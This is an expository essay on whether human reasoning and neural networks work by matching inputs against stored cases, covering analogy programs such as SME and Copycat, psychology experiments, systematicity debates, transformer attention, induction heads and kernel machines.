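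The problem "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what does 'xyz' change to?" is hard because "z" has no successor, and Copycat's alphabet doesn't wrap around to "a". When the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, and Copycat may then take apart some of what it has built and look for another interpretation. The most elegant solution treats the two strings as mirror images, since "abc" begins at the start of the alphabet and "xyz" finishes at the end. Then "a" corresponds to "z", right slips to left, successor slips to predecessor, and the answer is "wyz".

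Copycat shows how a program can revise its picture of a situation while it looks for a match. This suits claim A's account of perception. But the program has no memory of earlier puzzles and starts every one in exactly the same state. What it matches against is a fixed set of general concepts, so it offers little support for the idea that people think by retrieving past experience. (Researchers have since given puzzles of this kind to language models.)

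### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that SME left out the essential and hardest part of analogy, which is getting from a chaotic world to a suitable description of it. They called this high-level perception. SME was given its descriptions by a person, who had already decided that mass and attraction belonged in the account of the atom and had written them in a form that matched the solar system. The three critics suspected that this person had the analogy in mind. They also rejected the defence that a separate program could supply the descriptions later, arguing that perception and mapping can't be separated even in principle.

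SME's results depend heavily on how the descriptions are worded. Both descriptions in Rutherford's analogy contain the relation "attracts", although the forces are different, and SME matches relations only if their names are identical. Falkenhainer and colleagues tested the effect of this requirement on an analogy between water flowing through a pipe because of a pressure difference and heat flowing along a metal bar because of a temperature difference. With one of its normal sets of rules, SME made 14 local matches and three interpretations, and it ranked the right one first. When they allowed any relation to match any other, SME made 74 local matches and 26 interpretations. Four of these tied for first place, and two of those four matched temperature with the diameter of the containers rather than with pressure.

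Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that SME's descriptions usually include irrelevant and misleading facts, so the program still has to find the right match among wrong ones. And people didn't write all of the descriptions. PHINEAS, a program that uses SME as one component, was given an account of a hot brick cooling in water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored examples and found one in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal. It used SME to map the two cases, proposed a new process in which something flows from the brick to the water, and then used its other knowledge to infer that contact could serve as the path. Forbus and colleagues argue that this kind of alternation between mapping and adding to a description can explain how perception and mapping influence each other. The two could still be studied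 separately, just as biologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the circulation separately, even though they depend on each other.

They also made the same criticism of Copycat. Mitchell and Hofstadter had chosen its links and depths by hand, and its input is a string of symbols rather than an image. In a typical demonstration it handled 15 relations, against 88 for PHINEAS. It also can't connect two domains unless its designers foresaw the connection. Forbus and colleagues imagine asking it to change "Mercury, Venus, Earth" in the way that "abc" changes to "abd". The answer is "Mercury, Venus, Mars", because Mars comes after Earth. SME could find this if it had the order of the letters and the planets' distances from the Sun. For Copycat to find it, someone would have to specify in advance that "closer to the Sun" can slip to "earlier in the alphabet".

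PHINEAS is a good answer to the claim that perception and mapping are inseparable, but a weaker one to the complaint about ready-made descriptions, because people had still designed the vocabulary in which the other programs generated theirs. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, SME can't match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) in one scene with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee) in another, but it can if both scenes use GREATER, applied to loudness in one and size in the other. They respond that people face the same difficulty. Four-year-olds matched a black-grey-black pattern with a big-little-big one only at the level of chance, but they could learn to see the match with intensive practice or after learning a word for patterns like "symmetry". This makes it plausible that people gradually rewrite their knowledge so that relations can match. It also means that some of the work happens before mapping starts, and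 SME doesn't explain that work.

*Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, a more conciliatory paper from the time of the dispute, argues that the two sides were addressing different aspects of analogy, and that Gentner's theory starts from descriptions that already exist in the mind. Both sides have since conceded something. In *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that most models of analogy, including some of their own earlier work, used small, hand-coded examples and kept analogy apart from the rest of thinking. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she thought structure mapping was right to focus on relations, but that "revolves around" was just a symbol to the program, which had no model of what it meant. She also said that nobody had worked out how to extend Copycat beyond letters to the domains people care about.

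Matching two situations can be fairly mechanical once somebody has described them in the right terms, so a theory that explains thinking as matching also has to explain how people arrive at those terms. Goodman's argument has a similar lesson for claim A.

### Finding the right case in memory

In all of these demonstrations except PHINEAS's, someone had already chosen which two situations to compare. A person facing a new problem usually has to remember a useful case first. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) lists this as the first of four steps that researchers widely consider necessary: recognising a source, mapping it to the target, transferring information, and learning from the outcome. Recognising a source works quite differently from mapping it.

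In the classic experiments, published in the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a problem about a patient with a tumour. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. He couldn't send his whole army down one road, so he divided it into small groups that approached along several roads and arrived together.

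The story contains the solution, and people who had read it did better than people who hadn't. But many readers didn't use it until the experimenters hinted that it might help. After the hint, far more of them solved the problem, so they remembered the story and could map it but needed a reminder. This is a problem for the strong version of claim A, in which reasoning consists of retrieving a matching experience and adapting it, because readers often failed to retrieve a story they had read only minutes earlier.

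Hofstadter's memory of the Danish pier shows that people sometimes recall a case that shares only relations with the present one. But anecdotes like this can't show how often that happens, because people can't notice the analogies that don't occur to them.

Gentner and her colleagues studied what kind of similarity reminds people of an earlier case. People first read a large set of short stories. In a later session they read new stories, tried to recall any of the originals, and then judged how sound the comparison was between each new story and its original. In one original, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. She realises that he wants her feathers and offers him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One new story has similar characters, an eagle and a sportsman, but the sportsman kills the eagle with a bolt that carries her own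 feathers. In another, a small country is attacked by its neighbour with badly aimed missiles. The country offers to sell its neighbour some computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again.

Across the sets of stories, people were more likely to recall an original when the new story resembled it on the surface, as the eagle story does. But they judged comparisons like the one with the country story to be sounder. Falkenhainer and colleagues gave five such sets to SME. With its usual rules for analogy, it scored the country story at 22.4 and the eagle story at 16.8, matching people's judgements of soundness. With rules that counted only surface features and simple relations, it scored the eagle story at 7.7 and the country story at 6.4, matching the pattern of recall. Falkenhainer and colleagues noted that the second result doesn't simulate memory, because the program compared two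 stories at a time and didn't search a large store. Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus published a fuller account of the human experiments in 1993.

Forbus and colleagues describe retrieval as "stupider" and more driven by surface features than mapping. They think this makes sense for an animal with a large memory, since things that look alike tend to behave alike. *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, by Forbus and Hinrichs, describes a two-stage model that works on this principle, called MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"). The first stage turns each stored description into a list of numbers that ignores structure, and compares the lists with a quick calculation. Only the best candidate, and up to two more if they are close, go on to the second stage, where SME compares their structure. The first stage is crude enough to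 search a large memory, but it may discard a case like the general's story before SME can compare it.

These results support claim A as a description of memory. What people recall depends on how well it matches the present situation, and mostly on the kind of resemblance that exemplar models measure. But the results count against the idea that such matching accounts for reasoning. When people judge the country to be the better comparison, they set aside the kind of resemblance that guided their recall, much as people did in Rips's pizza experiment.

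There is also evidence that people can recall things without knowing it. Forbus and Hinrichs describe experiments in which reading one story changed how people interpreted a later one. The readers were sure that the second story was complete in itself and that the first had not influenced them, so only asking them what they remembered would have missed the effect. However, these unnoticed comparisons seem to happen especially between cases from the same domain, so they don't explain how someone might connect a story about a fortress to a problem about a tumour.

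Observations outside the laboratory seem to support claim A more strongly. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biologists' meetings and recorded how they reasoned. The biologists often used analogies without being given hints, and the analogies helped them explain odd results and plan experiments. This suggests that Gick and Holyoak's participants may have struggled because they had read a story on an unfamiliar subject for no particular purpose. Experts might store their cases in terms of the relations that matter in their field. PHINEAS does something like this when it indexes examples by their physical behaviour. Forbus and colleagues consider its retrieval psychologically implausible in general, but allow that it might be a reasonable model of how experts remember.

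But most of the analogies the biologists used in their research came from similar experiments or related organisms, where a case with the right relations is also likely to have similar surface features. Dunbar could also record only the analogies that someone in the room thought of. Gick and Holyoak knew which participants had read about the general, so they could count the people who failed to make the connection.

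## Whether step-by-step reasoning is made of analogies

A proof or a plan has many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. If reasoning is nothing but analogy, each analogy has to lead to the next, and the sequence has to produce a useful result.

Hofstadter describes such a sequence, which he calls the central cognitive loop. A memory moves from a person's long-term memory to their short-term memory as a single unit. The person then "unpacks" it into smaller units and the relations between them, and what comes out depends on what else they have been thinking about. They perceive these parts much as they would a scene in front of them. Perceiving them brings up another memory by analogy, which the person unpacks in turn.

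His example is a conversation, most of which really took place. Two friends pass a church, and one of them, a sceptic, notices what look like emergency sirens attached to the cross on the steeple. This brings up the American wartime slogan "Praise the Lord and pass the ammunition", which combines a belief in divine protection with a backup in case it fails. These ideas remind the sceptic of leaving some bags at an Italian hotel, where the staff stored them in a tiny chapel and a friend joked that they would be protected. That raises the question of whether sacred places are safer, and the companion mentions church roofs that have collapsed on worshippers. The companion then reverses the pattern of believers acting as if they doubt, and considers doubters who act as if they believe. This leads to a story about the physicist Niels Bohr, who hung a horseshoe over a door and said that he didn't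 believe in it, but that it was supposed to work anyway.

The loop describes well how a conversation wanders. Hofstadter himself calls everyday thought "a nonrandom stroll through long-term memory" and says it is nothing like problem-solving. In his account, thought gets its direction from each person's favourite concepts and from the discomfort of conflicting perceptions, which makes people look for another way of seeing the situation. This doesn't explain how someone reaches one particular conclusion, as a person proving a theorem has to.

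The conversation also contains an argument that the loop leaves out. The sceptic thinks that true believers shouldn't need sirens, because God would look after his flock, and especially the pope. The companion answers that Jesus was crucified. The loop can explain why the companion thought of Jesus, but not why the crucifixion is a good objection. For a Christian, one unprotected person so close to God is enough to refute the sceptic's general claim, however little a crucifixion resembles a siren on a steeple.

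Expert reasoning may be a better case for the reduction. A mathematician might choose the steps of a proof by familiarity, much as a chess master finds good moves. To show that the sum of two odd numbers is even, she writes them as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, as she usually does with odd numbers. The sum is 2m + 2n + 2, and from habit she factors out the 2 to get 2(m + n + 1), which is even. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, made a similar argument about written arithmetic in the 1980s. A child doing long multiplication sees a 7 above an 8, remembers 56, writes down the 6 and carries the 5. Each step is a small act of recall, and the child keeps the intermediate results on paper.

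The child does the same thing with whatever digits are in a column, and the mathematician's m and n stand for any whole numbers. This generality is a reason to doubt that reasoning is only matching repeated many times.

### Thoughts made of parts

In their 1988 critique *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a mind needs representations with parts that it can recombine. A tourist who memorises phrases from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, so one who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Thought is systematic in the same way, since nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John. The only explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn see is that the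 two thoughts consist of the same parts arranged differently.

They make the same argument about inference. Someone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". In a network with a separate unit for each whole statement, nothing connects these abilities. Such a network could draw the conclusion from lists of one, three or five people but not from two or four, or only from statements it learned on a particular day. Breaking a thought into units such as "John as the lover" and "John as the loved one", an approach they attribute to Hinton, doesn't help. If these units are atomic, they have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle".

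Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, found a way for patterns of activity to have parts. Each role in a structure gets its own list of numbers, and so does each thing that can fill the role. Suppose John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To put someone in a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other:

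- John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- The girl as loved one: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Adding these gives (4, −2, 3, 1) for "John loves the girl". Swapping the people gives (4, 2, 3, −1). Adding John and the girl without roles would have given (4, 3) both times.

The network can also recover who fills each role. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover's (1, 1), adds up each pair and divides by 2. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. Smolensky shows that exact recovery is possible as long as no role's list is a combination of the others and each role has one filler. Roles and fillers can be structures, so a thought can contain another thought, although the lists get much longer.

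Fodor's 1997 paper, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argues that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work. In a symbolic system, the symbol for John is present whenever the symbol for the whole sentence is, and it can affect what happens next. In Smolensky's system, the representation of John can be calculated from the four numbers, but it isn't a separate item among them. *Systematicity redux* describes the wider dilemma. Connectionists' theory of the mind is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they haven't offered an alternative to symbols.

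A network doesn't have to use role vectors, and someone could build one that can represent John only as the lover. But someone could also write a symbolic program with the same limitation, so both sides need a further assumption to explain why minds don't have it.

Experiments support Fodor and Pylyshyn about people but not about all networks. Phillips and Halford cite data showing that people do generalise purely from structure. In their simulations, two common kinds of network fell short of this, but networks built on tensor products, the operation that Smolensky uses, did not. (Whether today's models develop symbol-like mechanisms in training is a separate question.)

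Whether Smolensky's vectors are called symbols matters little for claim A. A system could use such vectors to match new thoughts against old ones without confusing the two sentences about John and the girl. But its patterns would need roles and fillers, which the feature lists in exemplar models don't have.

### A store of cases is not enough

Parts also solve a storage problem. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. Block wanted to show that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent, so he didn't need the machine to be practical.

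Storing every possible sentence in memory is far from practical. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁴⁰ to store. A person who heard a new sentence every second for 63 years would hear only about 2 × 10⁹. People therefore can't understand language by finding the same sentence in memory.

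This rules out exact look-up, but not exemplar theory, in which a new item only has to be similar to a stored one. Counting shared words is not enough to measure that similarity, though. "John loves the girl" has the same words as "The girl loves John" but a different meaning, and it shares no words with "he adores her", which may mean the same thing. To get such cases right, the measure has to take account of who does what to whom, so it has to work with the sentence's parts.

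Connectionists have questioned whether human thought is so open-ended. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although the grammar allows it. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that such sentences overload memory. People easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts clauses inside other clauses. They also often do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge covers more than they can work out in their heads.

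A mind that combines parts also needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. The cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that brains must be able to write values to memory and read them back, as a computer does. One of their examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads almost straight home. It seems to keep a running total of its position. If it has gone 30 metres east and then goes 40 metres north, it is 50 metres from home, in a direction it may never have walked before. Remembering an earlier journey wouldn't help much. The ant has to take the old total, add the latest stretch and store the result, and the method has to work for any distances.

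This is a strong argument that the ant calculates, but weaker evidence about how its brain does so. Neurons might hold the total as ongoing activity rather than as a stored symbol, and nobody has found the read-write mechanism that Gallistel and King describe. An associative memory could also hold the total if it could create a new key for each item and store keys as items. Matching would then retrieve the old total, but adding to it would still be a different operation.

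### One system of reasoning or two

Sloman (1996) argues in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* that matching and rule-following belong to separate systems. At a cash register, a person sometimes knows the right change immediately and sometimes has to work it out the way they learned at school. Sloman attributes the first kind of answer to an associative system, which draws on similarity and on what has occurred close together in time, and the second to a system that applies rules to symbols and variables. According to Sloman, the rule-based system can suppress the associative one, but not completely.

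His evidence includes problems in which people seem to believe two contradictory answers at once. In one, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80 to 90 percent choose the feminist bank teller, whom Linda resembles more. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so that answer can't be the more probable one. People who accept this may still feel that their first answer was right.

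Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, explain the conflict differently. Some 30 to 40 percent of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and another 18 percent seem to read the longer option as the chance that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller. On either reading, choosing the feminist bank teller is reasonable and doesn't have to come from similarity. But these figures come from different studies, and even if the two groups don't overlap, roughly 20 to 40 percent of participants made that choice for some other reason.

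Sloman also uses the selection task, a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one should turn over E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose E and 4 instead, apparently because these match the vowel and even number named in the rule. Gigerenzer and Regier reply that some formal theories of how to gather evidence also give answers that conflict with logic here, so someone drawn to two answers may be following two different sets of rules.

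They also object that Sloman's distinction is blurred. For example, a computer program can weigh many pieces of evidence at once, as Sloman's associative system does, while explicitly following the rules of probability. They recommend counting an inference as associative only if overlapping features or closeness in time can account for it. Defenders of claim A should welcome this definition because it would give them something to test.

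Evans and Stanovich (2013) quote several other critics of two-system theories, including one who says that a single system could explain the same evidence. A single system wouldn't necessarily help claim A, because two of the critics they quote, Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, propose a single account in which intuitive judgements are also based on rules. The contradictory answers in Sloman's examples don't prove that people hold both beliefs at the same moment either, since a person may switch between them or feel drawn to an answer they have given up. The evidence for two separate systems is therefore inconclusive, but the examples do show that people can recognise a good argument against an answer that still looks right to them.

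### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that many animals learn about relations they can perceive. But they argue that only humans reinterpret these in terms of higher-order relations, which depend on the roles things play and not on how they look.

Some experiments seem to contradict them. In one kind of test, an animal sees a pair such as AA and has to choose BB rather than CD, or sees EF and has to choose GH rather than JJ. Several species of ape have passed, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of pictures. These animals seem to understand that two relations are the same. But Penn and colleagues argue that an animal can pass by estimating how varied each display is and choosing the one that is about as varied as the first.

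An experiment with two baboons and two people supports this. All four learned the task with sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then reduced the sample to two icons. This made little difference to the people, but the baboons fell to chance when the icons were different and did as well as before when they were the same. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains the pattern. It is zero for any number of identical icons, log₂ 16 = 4 for sixteen different icons, and only log₂ 2 = 1 for two different icons, which is harder to tell from zero.

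Two baboons is a small sample, and other results show more sophistication. Baboons in another study treated two objects as the same if they had eaten both, however different the objects looked. Penn and colleagues agree that animals can learn rules that go beyond any particular perceptual cue, but don't think this amounts to reasoning about relations between relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn were more generous to animals, and were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Both views could be right, since an animal can see that one shape is larger than another without reasoning about relations between relations.

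The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview with Keith Holyoak, presents a more recent version of the theory. Holyoak distinguishes several Early Systems, which infants share with other animals, from a Late System that only humans have. Each Early System approximates relational thinking in one area, such as cause and effect. The Late System works in any area, first appears at about age three and develops until adulthood. Holyoak and his students told children a story about a genie who rolled his magic carpet into a tube to move jewels from one bottle to another. The children then had to move balls between two bowls too far apart to reach, using objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old thought of rolling up the paper without a hint. Children aged 10 to 12 almost always managed it, at least after a hint.

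Such stories can't show that the ability is absent before three, because younger children may fail for other reasons. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, cite an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned a grammar-like pattern from 16 examples, each repeated three times. Holyoak could attribute this to an Early System. The human difference may also lie partly outside the head. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, agrees with Penn and colleagues about what other animals can't do, but asks whether external symbol systems are the cause. If they are, a child might get better at explicit reasoning partly by learning to use words and written numbers.

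Holyoak attributes analogy in the strict sense to the Late System, so he can agree that it is central to human reasoning. But he thinks it is uniquely human, and it is slow to develop, unlike the fast comparisons that Hinton places beneath a thin layer of reasoning. Forbus and colleagues go further and argue that analogy needs symbols. They reason that people match relations and the things they relate, so they must represent both explicitly. In one test, their program learned from one or two worked examples how to solve related problems from an advanced physics exam. It used analogy to choose which equations to borrow, but it still had to work out the answer.

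### Finding a step and checking it

A student who knows that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b may write √(a + b) = √a + √b because the two equations look alike. But if a is 9 and b is 16, the left side of the second equation is √25 = 5 and the right side is 3 + 4 = 7. Matching can suggest either equation, but an equation is valid only if it holds for all numbers, however closely it resembles a valid one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about relations. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid because "slower than" is the same relation both times and is transitive, meaning that if A is slower than B and B is slower than C, then A is slower than C. Transitivity alone isn't enough, because "furrier than" is also transitive, yet turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are furrier than snails, and turtles are not slower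 than snails. Fodor and Pylyshyn object to Smolensky's suggestion that a word might have merely similar meanings in different contexts, because nobody has defined a similarity that would guarantee the conclusion.

The difference matters more as reasoning gets longer. If each step is a good guess with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of 20 steps are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. But valid rules, correctly applied, lead from true statements only to true ones, however many steps there are. People sometimes misapply rules, but someone else can find the mistake by checking the line where it happened. The check doesn't depend on how the line was found, so a teacher can apply it to a student's lucky guess, and a proof-checking program can apply it to a proof by an AI.

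Defenders of claim A can answer that checking is matching too. To use the rule "if P then Q, and P, so Q", a person has to see that the same P occurs in both places. But this match must be exact, and P can be any statement, including one unlike anything the person has heard before, so this kind of matching is itself a rule. A better answer is that an experienced mathematician probably checks much of a proof by recognising familiar moves and slows down only where something looks odd. But if a colleague disputes one of those moves, the mathematician can't settle the matter by saying that it looked right.

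Claim A is defensible in a weaker version, in which matching provides most of the steps people consider. The strong version, in which people also accept or reject every step by its resemblance to earlier cases, has trouble explaining very simple inferences. People who are told that all wugs are daxes and that Pim is a wug can conclude that Pim is a dax, although they have never come across wugs, daxes or Pim. Familiarity still affects how well people reason. In the selection task, they do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about vowels and even numbers.

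## How neural networks match an input to what they have stored

Claim B is easier to examine than claim A, because researchers can write down exactly what a neural network computes. Attention is the part of a transformer that looks most like matching. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do the same kind of calculation with different learned weights. A feed-forward network then processes the result at each position in the text separately.

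### Attention as retrieval

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. From each token's list, an attention head calculates three others. The query stands for the information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key for the kind of information a token can supply, and the value for the information itself. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, combines them in one formula:

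Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. For a single token, the head goes through four steps:

- It multiplies the token's query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products.
- It divides each total by √d to get a score. If the keys have 64 entries, a total of 16 becomes a score of 2.
- It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This is the softmax, and it produces weights that add up to 1.
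- It uses these weights to average the values.

Suppose the head is processing the word "it", and only two earlier tokens matter, "cat" and "mat", with scores of 2 and 0. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, the weights are 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88 and 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12. The output blends 88 percent of the value of "cat" with 12 percent of the value of "mat". If every number in the query were three times as large, the scores would be 6 and 0, the weight on "cat" would be 0.998, and the output would be almost exactly the value of "cat". The same formula can therefore blend values or look one up, and training can move a head towards lookup by making its scores larger.

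This has the form of the exemplar model's choice rule, which also takes an exponential for each stored item and divides by the total. Tripling the scores does what a larger c does in that model. Attention starts from the product of two lists, while the exemplar model starts from the distance between them, but even this difference can disappear. For ordinary straight-line distance,

(distance from query to key)² = (length of query)² + (length of key)² − 2 × (query · key)

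If all the keys have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every key and cancel out when the head divides by the total. The head is then an exemplar model in which similarity depends on the squared distance.

Exemplar theory is about stored experiences, but an attention head's keys and values come from the text the model is currently processing. Attention therefore retrieves from that text, not from the training data. The model's weights, including those that calculate the queries, keys and values, hold what it has kept from training.

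Queries and keys also have separate weights, so a token doesn't have to match the tokens most like itself. The query for "it" can match nouns instead of other pronouns, and the query for a verb can match its subject. A single list of features with one distance measure can't do this. Separate queries and keys are closer to the roles and fillers needed to tell "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John".

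### A memory that completes patterns

Research on associative memory also describes attention as matching. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can restore a whole one from a damaged or partial copy. A network of 1,000 units can hold only about 138 random patterns, even if small errors in the recalled patterns are allowed. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) proposed a modern version whose capacity grows exponentially with the length of the patterns, and showed that its update rule is the attention formula.

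The network starts from a partial pattern and replaces it with a weighted average of the stored patterns. It scores how well each stored pattern fits the partial one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose it has stored (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and it starts from (1, 0), a poor copy of the first. Multiplying (1, 0) by each stored pattern entry by entry and adding the products gives scores of 2 and −2. With no further scaling, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.982 and 0.018. The weighted average is (1.93, 1.93), so one update restores most of the pattern. A second update gives (2.00, 2.00).

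Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern when the stored patterns are well separated, which matters because a transformer runs each layer only once. If no pattern stands out from the others, the network settles near the average of them all, and if a few patterns resemble each other, it settles near the average of that group. Ramsauer and colleagues used these outcomes to classify the heads of trained transformers. They found that heads in the first layers mostly average over everything and those in higher layers average over a subset, so both kinds pool several items instead of recalling one.

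The equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks is exact only in a special case. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes this case as a single attention head with identity projection matrices, so the head uses the tokens' lists of numbers directly as queries, keys and values. A working transformer computes each of these with its own learned weights. A Hopfield network returns the pattern it matched, but a head can match on one thing and return another, as when someone looks up a word in a dictionary and gets a definition. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats ordinary attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network, and uses that network to design a new kind of attention layer.

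These results make it reasonable to call attention a form of associative memory. They don't cover the feed-forward networks between attention steps or explain what dozens of these steps do together.

### Copying what came next

Two attention heads in different layers can work together to continue a pattern that has appeared only once. Suppose a story introduces someone called Pim Tolliver and later mentions "Pim" again. In an early layer, one head adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Tolliver" includes the information that it follows "Pim". When the model reaches the second "Pim", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this information. That head attends to "Tolliver" and makes it more likely as the next token.

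Researchers call the second head an induction head. In its simplest form, it completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The model needn't have seen the name Pim Tolliver in training, since it is in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that these heads can in some sense work on unfamiliar kinds of text, as long as the earlier text is a good guide to what follows. It also argues that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models and on tasks beyond literal copying.

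*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models depend on these heads to predict artificial sequences of tokens. It switched off all the induction heads by replacing their output with zeros. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion still beat chance, but did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the models' success at this task, although such heads should be best at predicting sequences that repeat, as these did.

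Induction heads form during training rather than being programmed in. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a simplified transformer and a minimal task. The time until a head appeared grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

Induction heads are hard to classify as either matching or rules. The head finds "Tolliver" by comparing a query with keys, which is matching. But the procedure "find the last A and copy the B that followed it" behaves like a rule, because it works for any A and B, including a pair of tokens that have never appeared together before. A network can evidently use matching as part of a fairly general procedure.

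### Arithmetic with words

The embeddings that a network compares can also represent relations. The best-known example is that the embedding for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes out close to the one for "queen". Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for femaleness, with "king" at (9, 1), "man" at (1, 1) and "woman" at (1, 9). Then

(9, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 9) = (9, 9)

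which is where one would expect to find "queen". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and usually no single number has such a neat meaning.

The online essay *Analogical Reasoning and Creativity* works through the same calculation for "uncle is to aunt as king is to what?" Subtracting the embedding of "uncle" from that of "aunt" and adding the difference to the embedding of "king" gives the answer. The essay also describes a system trained on Wikipedia that learned a suitable embedding, then used simple geometry to solve verbal analogies of the kind found in IQ tests.

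This calculation does more than measure resemblance, because the difference between two embeddings represents a relation with a direction, which the calculation applies to a new word. But this is a very small part of what Gentner means by analogy, because it carries over one relation between two words, without the connected system of relations that made the solar system useful for explaining the atom. It also works poorly for relations with several correct answers. If "is a parent of" were always the same difference, a mother's three children would all need the same embedding.

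The usual way of running these tests also makes the method look better than it is. Programs generally exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers, because the word nearest to the result is often "king" itself.

### A weighted sum of training examples

So far, the matching has been between parts of a prompt or between words. A more ambitious argument for claim B is that a whole trained network works by comparing each new input with its training examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a theorem to this effect. Gradient descent is the usual training in small, error-reducing steps. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that keeps training examples and compares new inputs with them. Its output for an input x is

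output(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, K measures how similar two inputs are, each coefficient a determines how much an example counts, and b is a constant.

A very simple network with two weights shows how a network could fit this formula. Its output is w₁ × (first input) + w₂ × (second input). Suppose it trains on the example (1, 2) and its output is 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises w₁ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and w₂ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. This can also change the output for inputs the network has not trained on. For (2, 1), the output rises by 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. For (2, −1), the output stays the same, because 0.05 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.

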